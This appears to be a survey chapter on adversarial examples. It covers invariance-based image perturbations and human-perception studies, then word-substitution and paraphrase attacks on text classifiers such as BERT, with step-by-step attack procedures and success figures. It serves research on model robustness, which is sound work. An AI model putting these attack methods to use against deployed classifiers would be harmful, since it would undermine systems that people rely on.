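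The opposite problem is that a small change can give a picture a new meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple. The change had an ℓ2 norm of 19, and random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. They call ordinary adversarial examples "sensitivity-based", because the model's label changes when it should not. In their "invariance-based" examples, people would label the changed picture differently, but the model keeps its original label.

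They made such examples from MNIST digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within a budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label:

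| Digits shown | Attacks that changed the human label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ0 attack, about 26 pixels changed when successful | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, edited by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, edited by hand | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST networks with the 0.3 budget, assuming that no change of that size alters the digit. A proof of robustness that relies on the same assumption can be misleading. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model guaranteed to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples with that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the evaluators' labels on only 63%. On the examples edited by hand, it matched their labels on 12%. The proof was correct, but the evaluators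 saw many of the altered digits as different digits.

No other choice of ε would solve this. Suppose the nearest 5 to a certain 3 is closer, in the chosen norm, than a slightly shifted copy of the same 3. Any ε large enough to cover the shifted 3 also covers the 5, so the model would have to label the 5 as a 3, and any smaller ε leaves the shifted 3 unprotected. To avoid this problem, a distance would have to place every image with the original label closer than any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, since anyone who had it could label a new image by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour.

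Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 amount to 77 and 102 brightness levels, so the MNIST results don't show that 8 levels can change the label of a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues cite other work that used smaller budgets. With 16 levels, Co and colleagues could make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. With 25 levels, Sharif and colleagues reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and with 32, Tsipras and colleagues could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. All three budgets are larger than 8/255, but the smallest is only twice as large.

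### Experiments on viewers

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed for neural networks also affect people. Their 38 participants saw each image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), then flashes of high-contrast noise, and had to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The researchers computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, with blurring added to imitate the eye. They set ε to 32 levels so that people could notice the change but would still recognise the object given enough time. As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves its size and general appearance but breaks its match with the image.

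Participants made more errors on the adversarial images than on the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed these data and estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). In another part of the experiment, neither available answer was correct. Participants choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", this time with ε = 40. They chose the targeted class more often than chance, which damage to the image alone would not explain. The effect was statistically significant for quick responses but not for slow ones.

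The design depended on brief exposure, and Elsayed and colleagues report that the images generally did not fool people without a time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time for the cat-or-dog task. They misclassified 13.5% of adversarial images and 8.9% of controls, so the perturbation may also have worked by hiding useful detail.

They therefore designed three experiments with much smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Participants recruited online looked at two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. If the perturbations had no effect on people, participants should choose each version half the time.

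| The two versions | Participants | Preference beyond 50%, all budgets (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One made more typical of its own class, one less | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| One altered towards another class, one with the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Altered towards two different wrong classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each comparison has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, an attack might make a cat look more like a cat just by sharpening the photograph. The second compares perturbations with identical statistics, but adding one may distort the image more visibly than adding the other. In the third, people answered an odd question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. But they saw the same pair of images for both target classes, and their choices changed with the question, which a general preference for the sharper or cleaner image can't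 explain.

With changes of 2 levels, people in the third experiment chose the version that the attack predicted on 52% of trials. A neural network that had played no part in making the images did so on 85.3%. A person who followed the perturbation on 4 trials in 100 and guessed on the other 96 would also score 52%, and the same calculation for the network gives about 71 trials in 100. The human effect is reliable because the experiment was large, but it is far too weak to predict what one person will see in one image. It also appeared only when participants could not answer from the object in the photograph. When they had to classify single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. The experiments show that tiny perturbations can bias human choices, but they provide no evidence that people mistake an elephant for a clock as the networks do.

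Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to an adversarial image, including television static and collages of features. Correctly guessing the machine's label does not mean that a person would make the same mistake. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed the extent of the agreement, finding it weak and highly variable between participants and images. They attributed much of what remained to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, helped by a short list of possible answers. Once they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues later used subtle changes to ordinary photographs, which makes this kind of guessing harder.

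### Measures closer to perception

Researchers who want a measure closer to human perception than a norm often use SSIM or LPIPS. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and two identical images score 1. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images, and a lower value means greater similarity. Neither was designed to judge whether a change looks suspicious. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that imitates cracks, fading and dirt. On a traffic sign dataset, its images had an SSIM of 0.751 and an LPIPS of 0.2247. These scores indicate a considerable difference from the originals, but a driver may see nothing odd about a dirty sign.

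*IFAP* (input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation), a method from Doshisha University, tries to make the noise resemble the image that carries it. Yoshida and Okuda published it in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the method computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, then converts it into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform. It shapes the noise to follow an envelope derived from the strength of each frequency in the original image. A photograph of woven cloth, which has plenty of fine detail, can therefore carry more fine-grained noise than one of a smooth wall.

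Yoshida and Okuda judged naturalness with several computed metrics, including a new one, Freq_Cossim, which measures how closely the frequency profile of the noise matches that of the image. Cosine similarity compares proportions and ignores overall size, so doubling the noise would make it easier to see but leave such a score unchanged. Doshisha University reports that IFAP outperformed earlier attacks in structural and textural similarity and that its noise survived JPEG compression and blurring better. These results support the claim that the noise is harder for software to filter out. Tests on viewers would be needed to show whether people also find it less noticeable.

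### Whether invisibility matters

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers seldom need an invisible change. They classify attacks by what the input has to achieve, and look for a plausible case of each kind:

| Requirement on the attacker's input | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell it from the original | No compelling case found |
| It keeps the original content | A pirated boxing match that evades a copyright detector |
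| It looks unsuspicious | A disguise that gets past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| It delivers a certain kind of content | Spam or malware |
| None | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People watching a pirated match don't mind a cropped picture, so its distributor has no reason to keep pixel changes within 8/255. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker avoid detection for longer or deny responsibility, but they don't consider it a requirement.

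Wiyatno and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that imperceptible and inconspicuous examples have the clearest potential for malicious use. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since an "inconspicuous" change can be visible as long as nobody questions it. Invisibility is also useful when the attacker is protecting something. *SRAP* describes perturbations that people could add to photographs of themselves to disrupt face-swapping software. They would want the photographs to look unspoiled, though a faint visible trace would not defeat the purpose.

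A better defence of small budgets is that they make a model's errors easy to identify, whether or not the attack is realistic. Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2014 paper on FGSM and the critique by Gilmer and colleagues, had intended norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If a change is too small to alter what an image shows, the original label still applies and nobody has to check it. An error on such an image reveals something about the model even if no attacker would use it. This reasoning fails when the budget is too large, as the MNIST results of Tramèr and colleagues show, but it is much safer at 8/255 on photographs.

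Gilmer and colleagues argue that solutions to the toy problem have not carried over to other attacks, despite hopes that they would. They tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ budget. The network's accuracy fell to zero when an attack could change the background pixels by any amount but not the digit. Drawing a single random line across the image could also cause an error. This took a median of six tries and required no access to the network's parameters or training data.

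## How synonym and paraphrase attacks choose their words

An attacker cannot run FGSM or PGD directly on a sentence, because these methods make small changes to pixel values and a word can only be replaced with a different word. Most text attacks developed since 2018 start from a list of permitted replacements for each word. The attacker tries some of these on the model and keeps the ones that harm its predictions most.

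### Why a gradient step lands between words

The first layer of a neural network that processes text looks up each word in a table and passes on the word's vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers and shift them to increase the loss, as FGSM does with pixel values. But a vocabulary of 80,000 words occupies only 80,000 points in a 300-dimensional space, so the shifted vector will almost certainly not match any word, and the attacker can't enter it as text.

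Switching to the nearest word seldom helps, because after a short step that word is still the original, and after a long one it may have an unrelated meaning. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt by Papernot and colleagues, who searched the dictionary for the word whose difference from the original best matched the signs of the gradient. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) object in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that this work ignored meaning and grammar and produced incoherent text. They add that a reader would notice if every word in a text were replaced, even by a close neighbour.

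The gradient can still help an attacker choose from a list of real words. If w is the vector of the original word and ŵ the vector of a candidate, the replacement changes the loss by roughly

(ŵ − w) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient for the original word's vector. This is the linear approximation behind FGSM, restricted to jumps that end on a word. The fast gradient projection method of Wang, Yang and colleagues computes the gradient, makes the replacement with the largest product, and repeats until the label changes. One gradient computation covers every candidate at every position, whereas testing them directly takes one query each. They report that the method is about 20 times as fast as the fastest earlier attack, with similar success. It needs white-box access, however, and the approximation can be poor because the jump from one word to another isn't small. Most synonym substitution attacks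 are black-box attacks that submit altered texts and read the probabilities the model returns.

### Two replacements in a film review

Suppose a classifier gives each word a score, adds the scores, and converts the total s into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−s)). It scores "charming" at +1.2, "clever" at +0.9, "slow" at −0.6 and the remaining words at 0. The synonym sets allow "quaint" (−0.1) to replace "charming" and "crafty" (−0.5) to replace "clever".

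| Text | Total score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A charming, clever but slow film | +1.5 | 82% positive |
| A quaint, clever but slow film | +0.2 | 55% positive |
| A quaint, crafty but slow film | −1.2 | 77% negative |

The attacker needs both replacements, because "crafty" without "quaint" leaves the total at +0.1, or 52% positive. Only readers can judge whether "crafty" keeps the meaning of "clever" when it describes a film.

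To choose these two words, an attack needs synonym sets, a way to decide which words to replace first, a search procedure, and filters that reject ungrammatical or unrelated replacements. The open-source library TextAttack builds attacks from similar components. Its version of one well-known attack takes replacements from WordNet, uses a greedy search ordered by word importance, and does not change common function words or change the same word twice.

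### Where the synonym sets come from

The most traditional source of synonyms is WordNet, the lexical database that Dalvi and colleagues used against spam filters in 2004. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) accept every synonym that WordNet lists for a word. Most words have several senses, and the list mixes synonyms for all of them because it doesn't take the sentence into account. When Ren and colleagues picked WordNet synonyms at random as a control, "love story" became "honey taradiddle".

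The attack can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as a place or an organisation. The replacement is the most frequent name among those that never occur in texts of the correct class. This keeps the grammar intact but changes what the text claims.

Word vectors can be used instead of a dictionary to find synonyms. GloVe, a widely used set, derives its vectors from which words occur near each other, so "cheap" lies close to "expensive", which appears in similar sentences. Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016, adjusts the vectors to bring known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart. A word's synonyms are then its k nearest neighbours within a distance δ. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) chose k = 10 and δ = 0.5 for their defence, because larger values would let in words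 that aren't close synonyms.

Alzantot and colleagues set the maximum distance δ to 0.5 and took the 8 nearest neighbours. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to 50 words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If all vectors have length 1, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875, so the 0.7 limit admits words that are considerably more distant.

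Longer lists of candidate words make an attack stronger, up to a point. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran five attacks on AG's News, a collection of short news items in four topics, and varied the number of candidates per word. The model's accuracy fell as the lists grew, but barely changed beyond 50 candidates. They warn that a word's 50 neighbours are not guaranteed to all be synonyms.

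BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes account of the surrounding sentence, which WordNet and fixed word vectors do not. Google trained it to predict hidden words in a text, and developers turn it into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used one copy of BERT to suggest replacements that would fool another. They left the original word visible and took BERT's most probable words for its position, which keeps the suggestions closer to the original meaning than hiding the word would. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", for example, "dog" would fit just as well.

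BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so Li, Ma and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms when attacking film and restaurant reviews. BERT also splits rare words into pieces. If a word has three pieces, ten suggestions for each produce 1,000 combinations, which the attack ranks by BERT's fluency scores.

*BAE* (2020) describes a similar attack that masks the word and uses BERT to predict replacements. The attack can also insert a new word beside an existing one, which goes beyond synonym substitution because it lengthens the text.

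### Which words to replace first

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes one word at a time and scores the word's importance by how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. In the toy review, confidence drops from 82% to 57% without "charming" and to 65% without "clever", but rises to 89% without "slow". TextFooler would therefore start with "charming". If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the word's score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues, instead replaces each word with a blank and measures the change in the correct label's logit.

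A word can be important and still be a poor target if its synonym set contains nothing harmful. The method of Ren and colleagues, probability-weighted word saliency (PWWS), therefore multiplies two quantities:

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

The saliency of word i, Sᵢ, is how much the correct label's probability falls when an unknown word takes its place. ΔPᵢ is how much it falls with the best replacement on the list. In the toy review, "charming" is more salient than "clever", so its weight is 7% higher. But replacing "clever" with "crafty" lowers the probability by 29 percentage points, while replacing "charming" with "quaint" lowers it by only 27. "Clever" therefore scores slightly higher, and PWWS replaces it first. Both attacks produce the same text after two replacements.

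The saliency weights can't differ by more than a factor of e², about 7.4, because each saliency lies between −1 and 1. In a long review, few words affect the output much on their own, so the weights are nearly equal and ΔP largely determines the order.

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with simpler strategies on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The target was a convolutional network that takes words as input, and every strategy used WordNet:

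| Strategy | Accuracy | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.6% | – |
| Random synonyms | 45.4% | 22.0% |
| Synonyms chosen by gradient estimate | 37.4% | 20.5% |
| Best synonym, in reading order | 10.0% | 15.1% |
| Best synonym, most salient words first | 9.6% | 14.4% |
| PWWS | 5.5% | 3.8% |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from testing each synonym on the model, even when the attack works through the review from the beginning. Here a better order mainly reduces the number of replacements. The reduction was much smaller on a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word. The attack in reading order replaced 4.3% of the words there, and PWWS replaced 3.4%. The gradient estimate also did far worse than direct tests, although Wang, Yang and colleagues later got much better results from gradients with a different synonym list.

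The order in which an attack chooses words matters more when it can replace only a fixed number of them. Jin and colleagues had TextFooler replace its usual share of words but choose them at random. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler chose the most important words. On AG's News, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%.

In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) confirm that a text attack depends on choosing the right words, much as a pixel attack depends on choosing the right signs. Their convolutional network classified 87.6% of IMDB reviews correctly. Replacing words with random synonyms lowered this to 77.5%, while PWWS lowered it to 13.5%. PWWS was weaker than in Ren and colleagues' original experiments, especially against the bidirectional recurrent network, which had 27.3% accuracy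 under attack compared with 2.0% in the original. Wang and Wang didn't allow the attack to replace names, which may explain part of the gap.

### Searching through the combinations

Even a short text has too many variants to test them all. If each of ten words has five options, including the original, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible texts. Testing them all at 1,000 queries a second would take about 2.7 hours.

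A greedy search goes through the positions one at a time and keeps the best replacement at each. For the ten-word text, it tests at most 40 altered versions, plus ten deletions if it ranks the words first. The toy classifier adds word scores independently, so the best replacement at one position doesn't depend on the others, and the greedy search finds the best combination. In a neural network, the effect of one word can depend on another, so two replacements that seem to have little effect separately may change the label together.

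Greedy attacks also differ in how often they compare candidate replacements. According to Wang, Jin and colleagues, the method of Kuleshov and colleagues compares the candidates at all positions before every replacement. PWWS makes this comparison only once, at the start. For a 300-word review with five synonyms per word, PWWS makes 300 queries to measure saliency and 1,500 to test the synonyms before it replaces anything. TextFooler saves queries because it tests a word's synonyms only when it reaches that word in its ranking, and it often succeeds before it gets far down the list.

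Alzantot and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered versions of a text and combines the best ones:

1. Make 60 copies of the text and replace one word in each. The attack picks this word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and chooses the replacement that most increases the probability of the wrong label.
2. Stop if the most successful copy already receives the wrong label.
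3. Otherwise, keep that copy and produce 59 new ones. Each has two parents, which the attack draws at random with better odds for more successful copies, and takes every word from one parent or the other.
4. Replace one more word in each new copy, then return to step 2, for up to 20 generations.

Combining two parents can join replacements that work well together. But each replacement means testing up to four candidates, so the first generation alone can take 240 queries.

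The genetic search succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews that the model classified correctly, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the single-word replacement without a population succeeded on only 52% and changed 19% of the words. This simpler attack picked its words largely at random, so its result doesn't show that greedy searches are weak in general. TextFooler, a greedy attack that ranks the words first, later succeeded on 99.7% of reviews against a similar recurrent network while changing 5.1% of the words.

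Jin and colleagues present that result as a comparison on the same target model. However, their figures for the genetic attack are identical to those Alzantot and colleagues had published, so they may come from tests on the earlier network rather than from a new test.

### Filters for grammar and similarity

Alzantot and colleagues used a language model to check whether a replacement fits its context. They kept only the four of the eight nearest neighbours to which the model assigned the highest probability in the sentence. TextFooler keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. It then uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to encode the texts before and after the replacement as vectors, and rejects the replacement if the vectors' cosine similarity is too low.

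In a comment about computer-animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the sentence filter and with "diction" when it didn't. On short film reviews, dropping the filter made the attack stronger, lowering BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2%, but it also lowered the average similarity to the originals from 0.65 to 0.58. For the much shorter sentences of an inference test, average similarity fell only from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues explain that the filter's encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts this short.

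The filter may also let small changes accumulate. Jin and colleagues write that they compare each candidate with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the version the attack has already altered. If the attack follows the pseudocode, ten replacements could each pass and still leave the final text much less similar to the original than the threshold suggests.

Some obvious mistakes got past the filters. One altered sentence said that a man "is motorcycle", because the attack replaced the verb "biking" as if it were a noun. In another, "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money", because "testify" matches a different sense of "show".

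BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues, doesn't check parts of speech because BERT's suggested words already fit the sentence. It does discard altered texts whose similarity to the original falls below a threshold.

### How strong the attacks were on BERT

The first targets were small convolutional and recurrent networks, and they had almost no resistance. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to zero with 3.5% of the words changed and 524 queries per review. A recurrent network fell from 89.8% to 0.3%, with 5.1% of the words changed and 666 queries. BERT held out slightly better. Li, Ma and colleagues compared three attacks on it:

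| Test set and BERT's accuracy before the attack | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, 90.9% | Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG's News, 94.2% | Genetic search | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
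| Fake news detection, 97.8% | Genetic search | 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 |
| | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |

They tested the genetic search on only 50 film reviews and 50 fake-news articles, compared with 1,000 texts for the other attacks. Its poor results may be due more to limits on its word substitutions than to the search itself. Alzantot and colleagues designed it to consider at most four candidates for a word and change no more than a fifth of a review, whereas TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates and has no cap on how much it changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues used the same kind of synonym set for several attacks and found that an improved genetic algorithm was the strongest attack in their tests.

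A percentage can also make the changes look larger or smaller than they are. TextFooler changed 22% of the words in news items and 6% in film reviews, or about 9 words in an average 43-word news item and 13 in an average 215-word review. In an 885-word article from the fake-news collection, it changed about 100 words, ten times as many as BERT-Attack did. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real.

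Whether BERT-Attack is stronger than TextFooler depends on the limits placed on them. Li, Xu and colleagues tested both on AG's News with the same limits: at most 50 candidates per word, changes to at most 30% of a text, a minimum similarity score and a maximum number of queries. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 19.1% under TextFooler and to 27.2% under BERT-Attack, so TextFooler was stronger, the reverse of the earlier result. The two attacks needed a similar number of queries, 317 and 339.

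The limit on queries was 50 times the number of words, or 2,200 for an average news item. Genetic and other combinatorial attacks performed poorly under this limit. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that such a limit is justified because almost no model stays accurate against an attacker with unlimited attempts.

Attacks on inference tests change even fewer words. In these tests, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, from 89.4% to 4.0% with 60 queries per pair. It changed 18.5% of the words in the second sentence, or one or two words out of eight.

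Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search succeeded on 70% of SNLI examples against a simpler network, changing 23% of the words. Their simpler attack without a population never succeeded on SNLI, because a 25% cap on changed words allows only two replacements in a nine-word sentence.

### Confidence when the label changes

These attacks usually stop as soon as the label changes, like the minimum-norm attacks on images, but replacing a single word can move a text far past the decision boundary. In the toy review, the second replacement takes the classifier from 55% positive to 77% negative.

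The examples that researchers have printed vary accordingly. One negative film review from Alzantot and colleagues started at 78.0% confidence and ended as a positive one at 59.8%. Ren and colleagues give several cases in which a single replacement was enough:

| Replacement | Label and confidence before | Label and confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| funny → laughable | Positive, 96.7% | Negative, 74.8% |
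| hilarious → uproarious | Negative, 72.4% | Positive, 69.0% |
| great → big | Positive, 59.6% | Negative, 87.8% |
| nuclear → atomic | Science and technology, 74.3% | World news, 86.7% |
| publishing → publication | Business, 91.3% | Science and technology, 33.8% |

A confidence of 33.8% can win because AG's News has four classes.

How an attack chooses its last substitution also affects the result. If several candidates change the label, TextFooler and BAE choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, even if another would produce a more confident error. PWWS always uses the synonym that reduced the correct label's probability most when tested alone, which favours a larger change in the model's prediction.

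Ren and colleagues tried all five of their strategies on one negative review, which the network had classified as negative with 82.8% confidence. After attacks that replaced many words, the network classified the review as positive with between 50.04% and 89.5% confidence. PWWS raised its confidence in the positive label to 89.8% with a single change, replacing all or part of the reviewer's "1/10" rating with a 7.

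These are individual examples, so they show the range of possible outcomes but not the average. An attacker who wants a more confident error can keep replacing words after the label changes. The κ parameter serves the same purpose in image attacks. If the toy attacker also replaced "slow" with a word scoring −1.2, the total would fall to −1.8 and the confidence in "negative" would rise from 77% to 86%, but a reader would have one more altered word to notice.

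### Rewriting whole sentences

Synonym attacks leave the sentence structure alone. In 2018 two groups looked for adversarial examples among paraphrases, before large language models made rewriting easy.

Iyyer and colleagues built syntactically controlled paraphrase networks, which take a sentence and an outline of a grammatical structure and paraphrase the sentence to fit that structure. The networks learned from sentence pairs produced by back-translation, in which software translates a text into another language and back to get a different wording. The attacker requests paraphrases of the same sentence in several structures and checks whether each one changes the classifier's label.

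A paraphrase attack might change "A charming, clever but slow film" to "Though slow, the film is charming and clever". The toy classifier would still give +1.5, because it adds up the same three scores. A change of structure can only fool a model that responds to word order or to the surrounding words, such as a recurrent network or BERT. Paraphrases often change some of the words too, so when one succeeds, it may be unclear whether the new structure or the new words caused the error.

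Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin wanted changes that work on many texts. They started with paraphrases from back-translation, kept those that altered a model's prediction, and reduced the differences to general rules, such as shortening "What is" to "What's". They called these semantically equivalent adversarial rules. A synonym attack has to search again for every text, but anyone can apply a rule without querying the model again. A rule that changes many predictions also points to a systematic weakness that developers can correct. According to Jin and colleagues, human evaluators rated the adversarial examples from these rules as better than ones that people had written.

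Wang, Yang and colleagues note that sentence-level attacks take longer to generate, and Wang, Jin and colleagues note that paraphrasing often fails to preserve the original meaning. The usual limit on the number of changed words doesn't help here, because a paraphrase may move or replace almost every word and still mean the same, while a single added "not" can reverse the meaning. Without that limit or synonym sets, the attacker has to rely on an automatic similarity score or human readers to check that the meaning is preserved.

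## Whether the altered text still means the same

In one experiment, readers gave the original label to 93% of TextFooler's altered texts, but another group of researchers estimated that only about 4% of its successful attacks preserve the meaning. Much of the gap exists because the two groups of researchers asked different questions.

### Four conditions that can come apart

People who call a text attack "imperceptible" may mean that readers notice nothing odd, that the meaning is the same, that the correct label is the same, or that the text is grammatical and natural. A replacement can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The first four rows below are examples from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, who took three of them from a Shakespeare sonnet:

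| Change | What it spoils | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| "a summer's day" → "a winter's day" | Meaning | Grammar |
| "Shall I compare thee" → "Shall I compares thee" | Grammar | Meaning |
| "Shall I compare thee" → "Am I gonna compare thee" | The impression that nobody has altered the text | Meaning |
| "why" → "wherefore", when the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English | Correct label | Meaning |
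| "a lovely film about a violinist" → "a lovely film about a cellist" | Meaning | Correct label (positive) |

The last change is harmless in a sentiment test but can change the correct answer in a test of logical entailment. "A violinist bows to the audience" implies that a violinist is bowing, but not that a cellist is. If an attack made this swap and the model changed its answer to "does not follow", the attack would count as a success even though the model was right. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey, describes the requirement as keeping the "should-be" output unchanged.

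A reader who can compare the altered text with the original can always find the changed word, but one who has only the altered text can at most suspect that something is wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore distinguishes attacks meant to keep the text looking the same, for example through small misspellings, from attacks meant to preserve its meaning.

An attack that relied on ordinary word vectors could turn "The rooms are cheap" into its opposite. Counter-fitting makes such swaps rarer, but a replacement can still reverse the meaning in context. TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" in one film review, and "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable" in another. BERT's prediction for the second review moved from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive, which isn't clearly a mistake.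 Other replacements are synonyms in the wrong sense. *AdvExpander* (2020) gives the example of replacing "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised".

### What the replacement words are

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced many of these failures to the lists of candidate words. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet gives "commend" as a synonym for that sense. It gives "urge" and "advocate" for a different sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. PWWS, the attack by Ren and colleagues, accepts all three as candidates.

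Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 examples that PWWS had made from AG's News, in which about 26,600 words had been replaced. They used software to identify the sense of each original word. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for that sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for another sense of the word. Nearly all the rest were different forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense.

They then looked at the other sources of candidates, taking 30 for each word that TextFooler had replaced. The table gives the average number of each type:

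| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee based these counts on WordNet and did not ask people to rate "everything else", so a good replacement that WordNet doesn't list counts as a bad one. Still, when 27 or more of the 30 words are unlisted, an attack depends heavily on its filters.

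The filters were weak at rejecting wrong-sense synonyms and other forms of the same word. Similarity between word vectors separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.63 at separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms. Other forms of the same word tended to be closer to the original than true synonyms were, so a stricter threshold favours replacements like "recommends" for "recommend".

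Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses to compare texts, gave nearly the same similarity scores whether they replaced words with synonyms or antonyms. When they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, not far below the 0.85 that attacks often require. Grammar checking was unreliable too. They put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into a wrong form in 1,039 news items where LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, had found no errors. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per item.

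### Filters set to match human judgement

Morris and colleagues had already studied how the success rate changes when the filters match human judgment. They first had crowdworkers judge successful examples from TextFooler and from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search, with 100 examples for each combination of attack and dataset and ten ratings per example. The workers saw both versions with the differences highlighted and rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set.

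The wording of the question put to human judges affects their answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two long texts "similar" if the texts share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. Jin and colleagues, who designed TextFooler, had asked their judges to compare each altered text with the original and label it similar, ambiguous or dissimilar.

In a separate test, workers saw original and altered film reviews one at a time and guessed whether a computer had changed each one. They recognised 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 18.6% of the originals, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of the examples from TextFooler and about a third of those from the genetic search.

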